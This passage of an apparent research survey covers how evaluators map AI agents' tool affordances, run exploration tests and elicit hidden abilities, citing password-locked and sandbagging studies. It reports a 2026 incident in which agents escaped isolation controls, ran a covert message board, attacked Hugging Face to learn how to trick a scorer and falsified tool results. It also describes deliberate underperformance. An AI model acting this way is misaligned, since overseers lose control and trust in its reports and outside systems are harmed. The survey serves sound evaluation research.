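| Staff directory | Network | Query |
| Shared calendar | Network | Read, write |
| Code execution in a closed sandbox | Filesystem, shell and processes | Execute |
| Browser signed in to the user's accounts | Browser, network, credentials | Depends on the website |

Surfaces are better for deciding what to protect than for finding chains. A reviewer can quickly see that the browser needs attention because it exposes three surfaces, including the user's logins. But the directory and the calendar get the same label because the agent reaches both over the network, even though only the calendar lets it change anything. The labels also don't show that the directory supplies the addresses the calendar needs. To find that link, a reviewer would need labels for inputs and outputs like those in DecompBench.

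### Paths an agent would not complete

A map can contain links that don't exist, and an agent may fail to follow real ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *AgentRaft*, a study of agents that pass on more data than their users intended. They built four test agents with 233 functions in total. Human annotators identified 720 pairs in which one function's output could supply data to another. Using the functions' formats and descriptions, the software found 653 of these links and added 42 false ones. The false links appeared mainly where descriptions were similar, as with tools for logging and for retrieving data.

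Such errors accumulate along a path. If each link in the graph has a 94% chance of being real, independently of the others, there is an 83% chance that all the links in a three-link path are real.

Lin and colleagues then generated 2,370 prompts, each designed to lead an agent along a particular path. The agents followed the intended path in 2,207 cases, or 93%. In the rest, they mostly misread the request, chose a different tool or stopped because something was missing, such as an identifier from an earlier step.

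This success rate is high partly because the prompts steered the agents along the paths. An ordinary request might never lead an agent there, and researchers have to let agents explore to learn how often they find such paths unaided. SCAN-MCP's confirmations have the same limitation because the testers made the calls themselves. The 19 chains show what the tools allow, but not what an agent would do with them.

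### Paths missing from the map

The 67 links that AgentRaft missed matter more for safety. If software finds 91% of links, and we again assume it finds each one independently, it will find every link in a three-link path only about 75% of the time. The missed links typically involved unusual data formats or dependencies that the functions' specifications left unclear.

Other paths run through external services. Suppose one tool adds a task to an online project tracker, and the tracker emails everyone assigned to it. The agent can therefore send messages even though the tool's code contains no email function. SCAN-MCP can sometimes infer that two tools share a remote database if the server's code shows one writing to it and the other reading from it, but it can't detect rules that operate inside the service.

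Wrong tool descriptions can make a map omit real effects or include paths that don't exist. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found mismatches in 9.93%. In the paper's illustration, a weather tool's description mentions only weather queries, but the tool also records the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A map based on the description would omit all three effects. Descriptions that promise too much were especially common. For example, a tool that claims to search both local and cloud files but searches only local ones would add a false path to the map. The first stage of the census had no protection against such errors, whereas SCAN-MCP largely avoids them by reading the code.

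SCAN-MCP examines each server separately, although users often connect an agent to several. In the census, only two of the 1,360 servers could bring in outside text, read private data and send data out without help from another server. Nearly every combination of these three abilities therefore involves more than one server.

Checking every pair of tools in SCAN-MCP's collection would take about 8.1 billion judgements and cost more than $3 million at the rate Zha and colleagues measured on one server. A deployer using ten servers with nine tools each would have 8,010 pairs to check, at a cost of about $3. The greater difficulty is that servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts and credentials even when neither server's code mentions the other.

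*MCPHunt* (2026) ran agents with several servers and found that data moved in ways that violated policy at rates of 11.5% to 41.3%, depending on the model. In a descriptive analysis of part of the results, the mechanism that moved the data predicted violations better than the choice of model did. These findings suggest that mapping tools across servers is worthwhile, though SCAN-MCP doesn't yet do it.

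Code execution and browsers are hard to represent in a graph, as they are in the fixed-point table. Linking such a tool to everything it could process makes the map too crowded to be useful, but keeping only the obvious links leaves out most of the possibilities. These open-ended tools are also becoming more common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools and used download counts to estimate their use. Tools that act on their environment rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, drove this increase.

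### What a clean scan establishes

A clean scan means only that the program found none of the patterns it searches for in the code it could read. SCAN-MCP searches for flaws in single tools and for chains of up to four tools on one server. The fixed-point model gives a much stronger guarantee when its table lists every effect, but here a language model fills in the table and may leave some out. SCAN-MCP's filters removed eight real chains, so a scan can report nothing even when a real chain exists.

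Nobody knows how often this happens, since there is no complete list of the chains in real servers. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which traces how data moves through servers, offers a partial check. Its analysis detected 30 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities (93.8%). That is a good result, but these flaws had already been found, and undiscovered ones may be harder to detect.

A scanner can also report no problems because it failed to analyse the server properly. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), static analysis detected nothing in seven JavaScript servers from a deliberately vulnerable test set. When the researchers ran the servers, their tool identified all seven as high-risk. SCAN-MCP could miss risks in a similar way, because it excludes any tool whose function it can't find. It would report nothing for a server made up entirely of such tools.

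Chen and colleagues argue that, for agents with open-ended tasks and external tools, no static analysis can rule out unsafe behaviour in new combinations. They are right about agents with a browser or an unrestricted shell. But if an agent has a small, fixed set of narrow tools, a reviewer who can read all the code may be able to list every effect and so rule out particular outcomes. Anyone relying on a scan that found no problems therefore needs to know which tools it covered, which it skipped and whether any of them can browse or run code.

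## Finding affordances by letting agents explore

Static analysis works best on narrow tools, and it can't show whether an agent would find the paths on the map. Evaluators can address both problems by giving an agent work to do and recording everything it uses. If the agent sends a message through a calendar, the call will appear in the log even if nobody foresaw that use. But evaluators learn only about the paths that agents happened to take.

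### Running the search

The evaluator first writes down the nominal grant, including each tool's purpose and any credentials or network access it comes with. A single description of the test environment may be too coarse, because permitted access can differ between tasks. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes a research environment where an agent could have a shell, a browser and a package installer. Some sets of tasks were supposed to run without internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or downloads, so the same web request could be within the grant in one run and outside it in another.

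The tasks should give the agent a reason to look beyond the obvious tool, so the evaluator removes that tool or sets a task that the intended tools can't quite do. The evaluator should also include some ordinary tasks for comparison. While the agent works, software outside its control logs every file, account, service and address it touches, including those it tries and fails to use.

Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example has to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved to another room. It has the staff directory, the calendar and a closed sandbox for running code, but no email. The evaluator might find these entries in the log:

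| Resource | Purpose in the nominal grant | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Looking up addresses | Looked up the colleague's address |
| Shared calendar | Booking meetings | Put the news in an invitation's description |
| Notes left in the sandbox by an earlier run | None (not listed) | Read them for advice on reaching people |

The directory entry matches the grant. The calendar entry would also seem to match if the evaluator compared only tool names, so the record needs to include each tool's purpose. The leftover notes are an affordance that nobody meant to provide.

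METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rates incidents in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and rates attempts at concealment separately. This is a sensible way to judge conduct, but an inventory of affordances should also include accidental discoveries, since an agent that finds a password by accident can still use it.

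The evaluator then repeats the runs with other tasks and larger budgets, and needs a way to decide when to stop. Suppose that after 40 similar runs, six of the resources in the log have each appeared in only one run. Leaving out one run at random would have removed an average of 6/40, or 0.15, resources from the inventory. This is also a reasonable estimate of how many new resources one more run would add, or about one every seven runs. The estimate applies only to independent runs of the same kind. Runs with a harder task or a larger budget could find far more.

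Evaluators can also plant harmless resources, such as a file containing a fake password, and count how many the agents find. If the agents find only half of the planted resources, they have probably missed some of the real ones too. But the planted ones may be easier to find because a person thought of them.

### Saving a tool chain for later

An agent that discovers a useful tool chain can save and reuse it. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 126 tasks that repeat the same work for several items, such as compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds from an online service. They wrote 21 basic tasks and made six versions of each. The easiest versions have three items that need three tool calls each, and the hardest have five items that need five calls each.

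In the ordinary condition, the agent made every tool call separately, and the model had to read each result and copy what it needed into the next call. In the other condition, the agent could also save a working sequence of calls as a short program, which the researchers call a skill, and run it again on new inputs. A checker rejected programs that had syntax errors or returned mostly blank results.

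GPT-5.2 completed 109 of the 126 tasks without skills and 114 with them. Its average use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, fell by 79%, from 1.23 million per task to 0.26 million. Token comparisons cover only tasks that a model completed both with and without skills, so they leave out any effort spent on skills that never led to a solution. Results varied widely across the eight models. GLM-4.7 went from 91 completed tasks to 108, while Kimi-K2-Thinking went only from 55 to 56.

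In the fixed-point model, a saved skill adds nothing to the closure, because it can only call tools the agent already had. But it lets the agent reach more of the closure before its budget runs out. An evaluator who clears the agent's storage after every run may therefore underestimate what a deployed agent that keeps its skills can do.

Skills also transferred to harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of the 21 hardest tasks without skills and 19 with skills it had saved from easier versions. With skills from the hardest tasks, it solved all 21. The paper describes this last test in one place as reuse on the same tasks and in another as reuse on different ones, so the perfect score may be partly due to repetition.

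Chen and colleagues then had four models exchange skills on eight hard tasks. With the skills that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had written, all four solved every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. Skills written by MiniMax-M2.1 were much less useful, with token use ranging from 18% lower to 48% higher. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that other agents can use one capable agent's discovery as a ready-made tool, even if they might not have found the chain themselves.

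Agents did worse when skills could call other skills. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, below its 87% without any skills. In a typical failure, a simple skill returned a blank field for a rare dog breed, the skill that used this result crashed, and the whole encyclopedia failed. Yet the share of skill runs that succeeded in this condition was often 95% to 99%, so an evaluator who looked only at that share would have expected much better results.

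### Finding a tool and calling it correctly

The agents in SkillCraft knew which basic tools they had, but *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) made some agents search for theirs. It ran five models as traders for 30 days in April and May 2026, using simulated money and live prices for six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. Every four hours, each agent gathered information and decided whether to trade. In one of the five set-ups, the agent had to search a large and varied collection of tools for the ones it needed.

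The researchers scored this search, which they call routing, separately from the share of the agent's calls that were valid. Of the four models with reported tool scores, Qwen3-Max had the lowest routing score, 0.736 out of 1, but 97.8% of its calls were valid. Grok 4.20 did better at routing, with 0.805, but only 66.6% of its calls were valid. GPT-5.4 did well on both, with a routing score of 0.920 and 99.8% valid calls.

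An exploration log that includes failed calls will show Grok's invalid ones, so an evaluator can see that the agent found the tool and that a clearer description or another attempt might make it work. The log will have no record of a tool that Qwen never found. An evaluator who logs only successful calls would miss both weaknesses.

An agent can make money because the market happened to rise, so its profits are weak evidence that it found the right tools. Grok earned the highest return in this set-up, despite having the lowest overall score for tool use. Over the month, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by returns but never in the ranking by tool use.

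The agents also made up for inefficient searches by searching for longer. An AI judge gave all four models more than 0.8 for gathering enough information, but only 0.581 to 0.731 for efficiency. With a tighter budget, some agents might have stopped before finding what they needed.

Reuse varied just as much in another set-up, where the agents had a memory that lasted from one trading session to the next. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one entry. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 93 entries and received the lowest score for using them. The ability to save discoveries helped most models in SkillCraft, but it evidently does not guarantee that an agent will save anything or use what it saves.

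### The July 2026 incident as a measurement

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past their isolation controls during cybersecurity tests and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was in effect a far larger, accidental search for affordances. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they had discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service meant for another purpose. This shared message board became central to the incident.

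The evaluation, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI did not include impossible tasks on purpose, but they had the same effect as the exploration procedure's tasks that the intended tools can't quite do. Time probably explains part of the difference, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task may keep looking until its budget runs out.

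OpenAI's data on reasoning effort are consistent with this. Agents with more reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text a model may produce while working on a problem, were more likely to take part in the message board. Some had budgets far larger than any in OpenAI's products. A test with small budgets and only solvable tasks might have found very little.

Training also mattered. OpenAI reviewed written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible and found that out-of-scope probing of infrastructure increased during training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found another way to do it and received a reward. Such rewards make similar behaviour more likely, so results from an exploration test on an early version of a model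 may be out of date by the end of training.

OpenAI had evidence of the message board well before July. Agents first wrote a file to the service in April and posted a request for help in May. In late June, a security alert led staff to the board, but the responders on duty advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. The logs had captured the behaviour, but staff failed to compare it with what the agents were supposed to be able to do.

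In a separate case disclosed in September 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to a public wiki even though their internet access was supposed to be read-only, according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki) and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour in the July incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so at most about 6% of them used the main board.

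More than 50 agents found the board within hours of the first message. The discoveries were hardly independent, because agents shared what they learned and gave one another work. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. It also notes that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards, citing an incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

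The other agents were therefore affordances too. Running the agents one at a time would have removed these affordances, and the test would have missed whatever the agents could achieve only as a group. Communication between runs also undermines the stopping rule described earlier, because 700 agents that learned of a resource from one message provide little more evidence than one agent does about how easy the resource is to find.

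The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in Redwood's summary of the investigation, reports that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Looking for specific solutions was less common. If Greenblatt is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the agents' incentive to seek out Hugging Face.

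The agents made part of this effort because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, as well as the answers themselves. They had soon found a general way to produce answers that the scorer accepted, and as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any check on the method. Agents may therefore explore in response to what they believe about a test, and the evaluator may not know what they believe without reading their reasoning.

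### What the investigators could not see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier training runs and the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm the report's figures on unsolved tasks, reasoning effort or training.

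They also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore could not repeat the evaluation without the message board, or with only solvable tasks, to see how much the board and the unsolvable tasks had each contributed. OpenAI's comparisons are suggestive, but they don't come from a designed experiment.

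OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for signs that an agent had used the board. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of what participants did, and METR estimates that they cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But they provide almost no evidence about the agents that didn't use it. Some of those agents may have looked for unintended resources and found none, while others may never have looked.

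The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens each. The investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. METR saw no specific case in which the agents lied, but could not rule it out.

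The logs were not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had deliberately falsified some tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts, although every case it found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records. Either way, an evaluator should keep a log that the agent cannot reach, because a resourceful agent may find and alter a log within its reach.

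### When an agent finds nothing

One log entry is enough to show that an agent could find and use an unlisted resource in that setting, but it doesn't show how reliably the agent could do so again. The setting in the OpenAI case included unusually large budgets, unsolvable tasks and many other agents, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The discovery applies to a deployed agent only to the extent that the agent has the same opportunities in its environment.

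When agents find nothing, the result is much harder to interpret. The resource may not exist, the agent may have failed to recognise or operate it, or the agent may never have looked. For a resource that does exist, let *a* be the chance that an agent tries to find and use it in a given run, and *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The expected discovery rate is then *a* × *s*. A rate of 1% could come from an agent that always tries and nearly always fails, or from one that tries once in a hundred runs and always succeeds. The agent that rarely tries could become far more dangerous if a new prompt or further training made it try more often.

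The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's preliminary experiments with its production harness and prompt suggests how much an agent's inclination can change with its set-up. Suppose agents compromised out-of-scope systems in 20% of runs with the research set-up and 0.2% with the production one. An evaluator would need 14 independent research runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one compromise, but 1,497 production runs for the same chance. After 50 production runs, the evaluator would still have about a 90% chance of having seen none.

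OpenAI says in one passage that the production harness is ChatGPT's and in another that it belongs to Codex, its coding agent. A different harness can also change which tools an agent has or how well it can use them, so propensity may not explain the whole drop. But if the behavior doesn't appear in a production run, that is not evidence that the model has lost the ability it showed in the research environment.

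Failed attempts in the log can help distinguish between the explanations, since they show that the agent looked and that something stopped it. If there are no attempts, the evaluator can point out the resource in a safe copy of the environment and ask the agent to use it. If the agent then succeeds, it was already able to use the resource but had either not noticed it or not tried.

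## Drawing out an agent's best performance

An agent that fails a task may still be able to do it. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that passed 1 of 48 runs (2%) on a set of construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. It had used up the limit before writing anything. With double the limit, it passed 32 of 62 runs (52%).

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools, computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the recorded score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. First scores are usually too low, because a flaw in the set-up can easily make a capable agent fail but rarely lets an incapable one succeed.

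### METR's 2024 guidelines

Much current practice goes back to guidelines that METR published in 2024. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make every improvement first. METR chose this aim because someone who steals or downloads a model can retrain it, and because the users of a popular model will try far more prompts and tools than any test team. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the tasks in a test while leaving its underlying abilities intact.

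The evaluator begins with basic fine-tuning (further training on examples) so that the model follows instructions, uses tools properly and keeps working towards a goal. The evaluator then gives the model the best available scaffold, which should at least let it reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long to fit in its input. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest.

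Next, the evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks and measures it on a separate test set. Without this separation, the improvements could fit the tasks too closely. For example, a note that the design team's calendar is listed under "Studio" would raise the office assistant's score on one task and help with nothing else. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the improvements fit the development tasks too closely.

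METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a simple fix would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more effort would help. A tradeoff has an easy fix for one kind of task, but that fix may cause trouble on others.

| Failure | Example with tools | Treatment |
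|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The prompt gives the wrong syntax for the calendar tool, so every call fails | Fix it wherever it appears, including on the test set |
| Real | The agent looks up an address but cannot make use of it many calls later | Try to fix it on the development set, and count any failures on the test set |
| Tradeoff | The browsing tool misreads certain websites, and each needs its own correction | Treat it as spurious, or work on it in the development set and count what remains |

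The evaluator keeps working on the development set until they have fixed all the spurious failures and have either dealt with every other major type of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found new ones appearing. If a spurious failure occurs on the test set, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, correct it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

Counting a run that failed because of wrong syntax as a success is generous, because an agent that made this mistake on the third of 20 calls might otherwise have failed on the tenth for lack of ability. METR accepts errors that overstate ability, and warns researchers not to use their discretion over reruns to lower a score. This is sensible when the purpose is to rule out a danger, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well a product will work.

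Sorting the failures also takes judgement. METR suggests that an attentive person with no expertise in the task should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and that a third party should check the classification against transcripts of the failed runs. METR presented these guidelines as reasoned guesses. At the time, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behave differently.

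### What evaluators have changed since

The biggest change is in how long agents may work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests frontier models at several token budgets instead of one. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute reports how reliably a model succeeds and how hard a task it can solve at each budget. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computation still lets models solve harder tasks. In 2025, AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments and an explanation of why it analyses agents' transcripts.

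Evaluators have also put more work into scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of task length, and that METR treats its published results as lower bounds. This work can matter a lot, since the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points in Starace's own experiment.

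But tuning makes models harder to compare, because a higher score may only mean that a team worked harder on that model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a few simple methods in the same way to every model, and describes its results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out. Using the same methods for every model is better for tracking progress, but a developer deciding whether one particular model is dangerous should tune.

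### Prompts and tool descriptions

Changing the prompt is the easiest form of elicitation and requires no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The most useful additions are often plain facts about the agent's situation, such as today's date, how the tools work or how much of the budget is left. In the power-electronics tests, the scaffold enforced a limit that the agent could not see. When the researchers added a notice of the remaining budget, the agent used it to stop in time.

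Tool descriptions are part of the prompt. If the description of a calendar tool omits the date format, every booking may fail, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent cannot schedule meetings. Adding the format is a fair correction. But if the description also explained that the agent can send messages by editing an invitation, it would reveal the tool chain, and the evaluator could no longer test whether the agent can find it.

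In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

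The line matters less when the question is how much harm an agent could do, because an attacker could give the agent the same hint. An evaluator can run the test with and without the hint and report both scores.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can remove refusals and bad habits that no prompt can remove. It can also teach the model something new, in which case the higher score no longer measures what the model could do before. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and in most cases the models then won nearly every game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

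Supervised fine-tuning needs good demonstrations, which may not exist for tasks beyond human experts. If evaluators can at least recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This works only if some early attempts succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning gives no estimate of what better tools or scaffolds would add.

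### More reasoning tokens

*Claw-Eval* (2026) compared three levels of reasoning effort on 161 tasks. GPT-5.4 gained little from more reasoning, scoring 57.8% at the low setting, 61.5% at medium and 60.2% at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% at low, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high. An evaluator who had tried only the first two settings on Gemini would probably have decided that more reasoning was not worthwhile.

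Some of Gemini's gain may come from using its tools more, since it averaged 5.9 tool calls per run at the low setting and 11.6 at the high one. More effort does not always help, though. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort and scored 1.0 points lower on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Repeated attempts

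Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts (*p* = 5%) and gets 50 attempts (*k* = 50), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. An agent that looks almost useless in a single trial could therefore be quite dependable for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

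Attempts are not independent if one affects the next. An earlier run may leave useful files behind, a website may lock an account after several failed logins, or agents may share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

The formula also misleads when *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent scores 5% on a benchmark because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Fifty attempts at each task will still give 5%. If it solves half of the tasks 10% of the time and the other half never, 50 attempts at each will raise its score to about 50%. The evaluator should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. This requires a fair number of runs per task, since five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

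Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. In *InfoOrgBench*, using the answer key to pick the best of three runs raised the score by 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the key lowered the score by 0.2 points with one method and raised it by 0.5 with another, while using three times as many tokens. An attacker can usually tell whether a login has worked, but someone who wants an accurate summary of a large archive has no easy way to check it.

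Evaluators can spend the same number of tokens on several short attempts or one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but each increase in tokens helped less than the last. Past a certain point, starting new sessions improved results more than continuing the old one. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least on tasks such as software engineering, where the agent's work accumulates in its environment. This makes sense because a fresh attempt discards that work.

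### Success against token budget

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing data from two cybersecurity tests. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens, roughly 10 to 1,000 times those in typical published tests. The scaffold summarised earlier work when the text grew too long, and the agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. Because an agent could get multiple-choice questions right by repeated guessing, the researchers removed them from one benchmark that contained some.

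Scores on mathematics, command-line tasks and expert knowledge kept rising well past the usual computation budgets. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets than older ones. But AISI reports that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak.

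*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's March 2026 study with the company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with 80% probability. It estimated that the best models' time horizon on its short cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

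Long tasks benefit most from a larger token budget because they require more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The budget also affects how fast the field seems to be progressing. Over the past year's models, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

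Other tests found much smaller gains from larger token budgets. In a testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, and gains had already slowed after 150,000. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents used extra tokens to refine their original strategy when they needed a different one.

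These results conflict less than they seem to. Going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens is a single doubling, while going to 50 million is more than four, so a gain could easily appear over the larger increase but not the smaller one. The models and tasks also differed. An evaluator who sees a flat curve should check how wide a range of budgets it covers before concluding that the agent has reached its limit.

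### Testing elicitation on hidden abilities

A low score after much effort could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used the wrong methods. To find out which methods work, researchers hide a known ability in a model and see which ones recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. If a model scores 20% when locked and 70% with the password, a method that brings it to 60% has recovered 80% of the gap.

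The locked abilities included programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. When the task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a worked solution. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, performance often stayed well below the target no matter how many there were.

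Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model so bad at the subject that it produced few correct solutions to reinforce during training.

Later researchers built locks that were harder to break. In a circuit-broken model, extra training also changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several methods on two versions of Mistral. Their own method looks for attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) whose activity becomes less coordinated when the model is hiding an ability, and adjusts only those heads. The table shows the accuracy after each method,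 in per cent.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
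| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No method was best on all four models, so an evaluator who relied on a single method could be badly misled. Fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked models. This may not contradict the earlier results, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and the tests were multiple-choice, a format for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations.

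Adding noise to a model's weights has been less effective at revealing hidden capabilities than it first seemed. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) proposed it as a test for sandbagging, on the idea that random changes to the weights would disrupt the hiding before they damaged the ability. The test failed on all four models in the table and on all eleven password-locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026).

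Le and colleagues got much better results by editing the model's internal activity directly. They recorded the activity while the model was answering honestly and while it was hiding its ability, and found the direction in which the two differed. They then set the activity along that direction to its honest value at a few layers. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning.

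However, the researchers obtained the honest recordings for these models by supplying the password, and an evaluator who has the password does not need the method. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the start of the model's answer and using the resulting activity as a stand-in for honest behaviour. Le and colleagues partly solved it by finding a direction from school science questions that also unlocked hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so an evaluator might need honest behaviour on only one harmless topic. Their edits did not restore coherent answers from a circuit-broken model.

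Nearly all of these experiments tested single answers, not long runs with tools. A password lock is a simple rule, and abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to draw out. A method that fails on locked models is clearly unreliable, but one that succeeds may still fail on a model that nobody locked on purpose.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model during an evaluation. Unlike ordinary failures, it can cause an error in the estimate that extra effort by the evaluator doesn't reduce. If a model deliberately fails every attempt, *p* is zero, repeated attempts add nothing, and the curve of success against tokens stays flat, so its results look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability.

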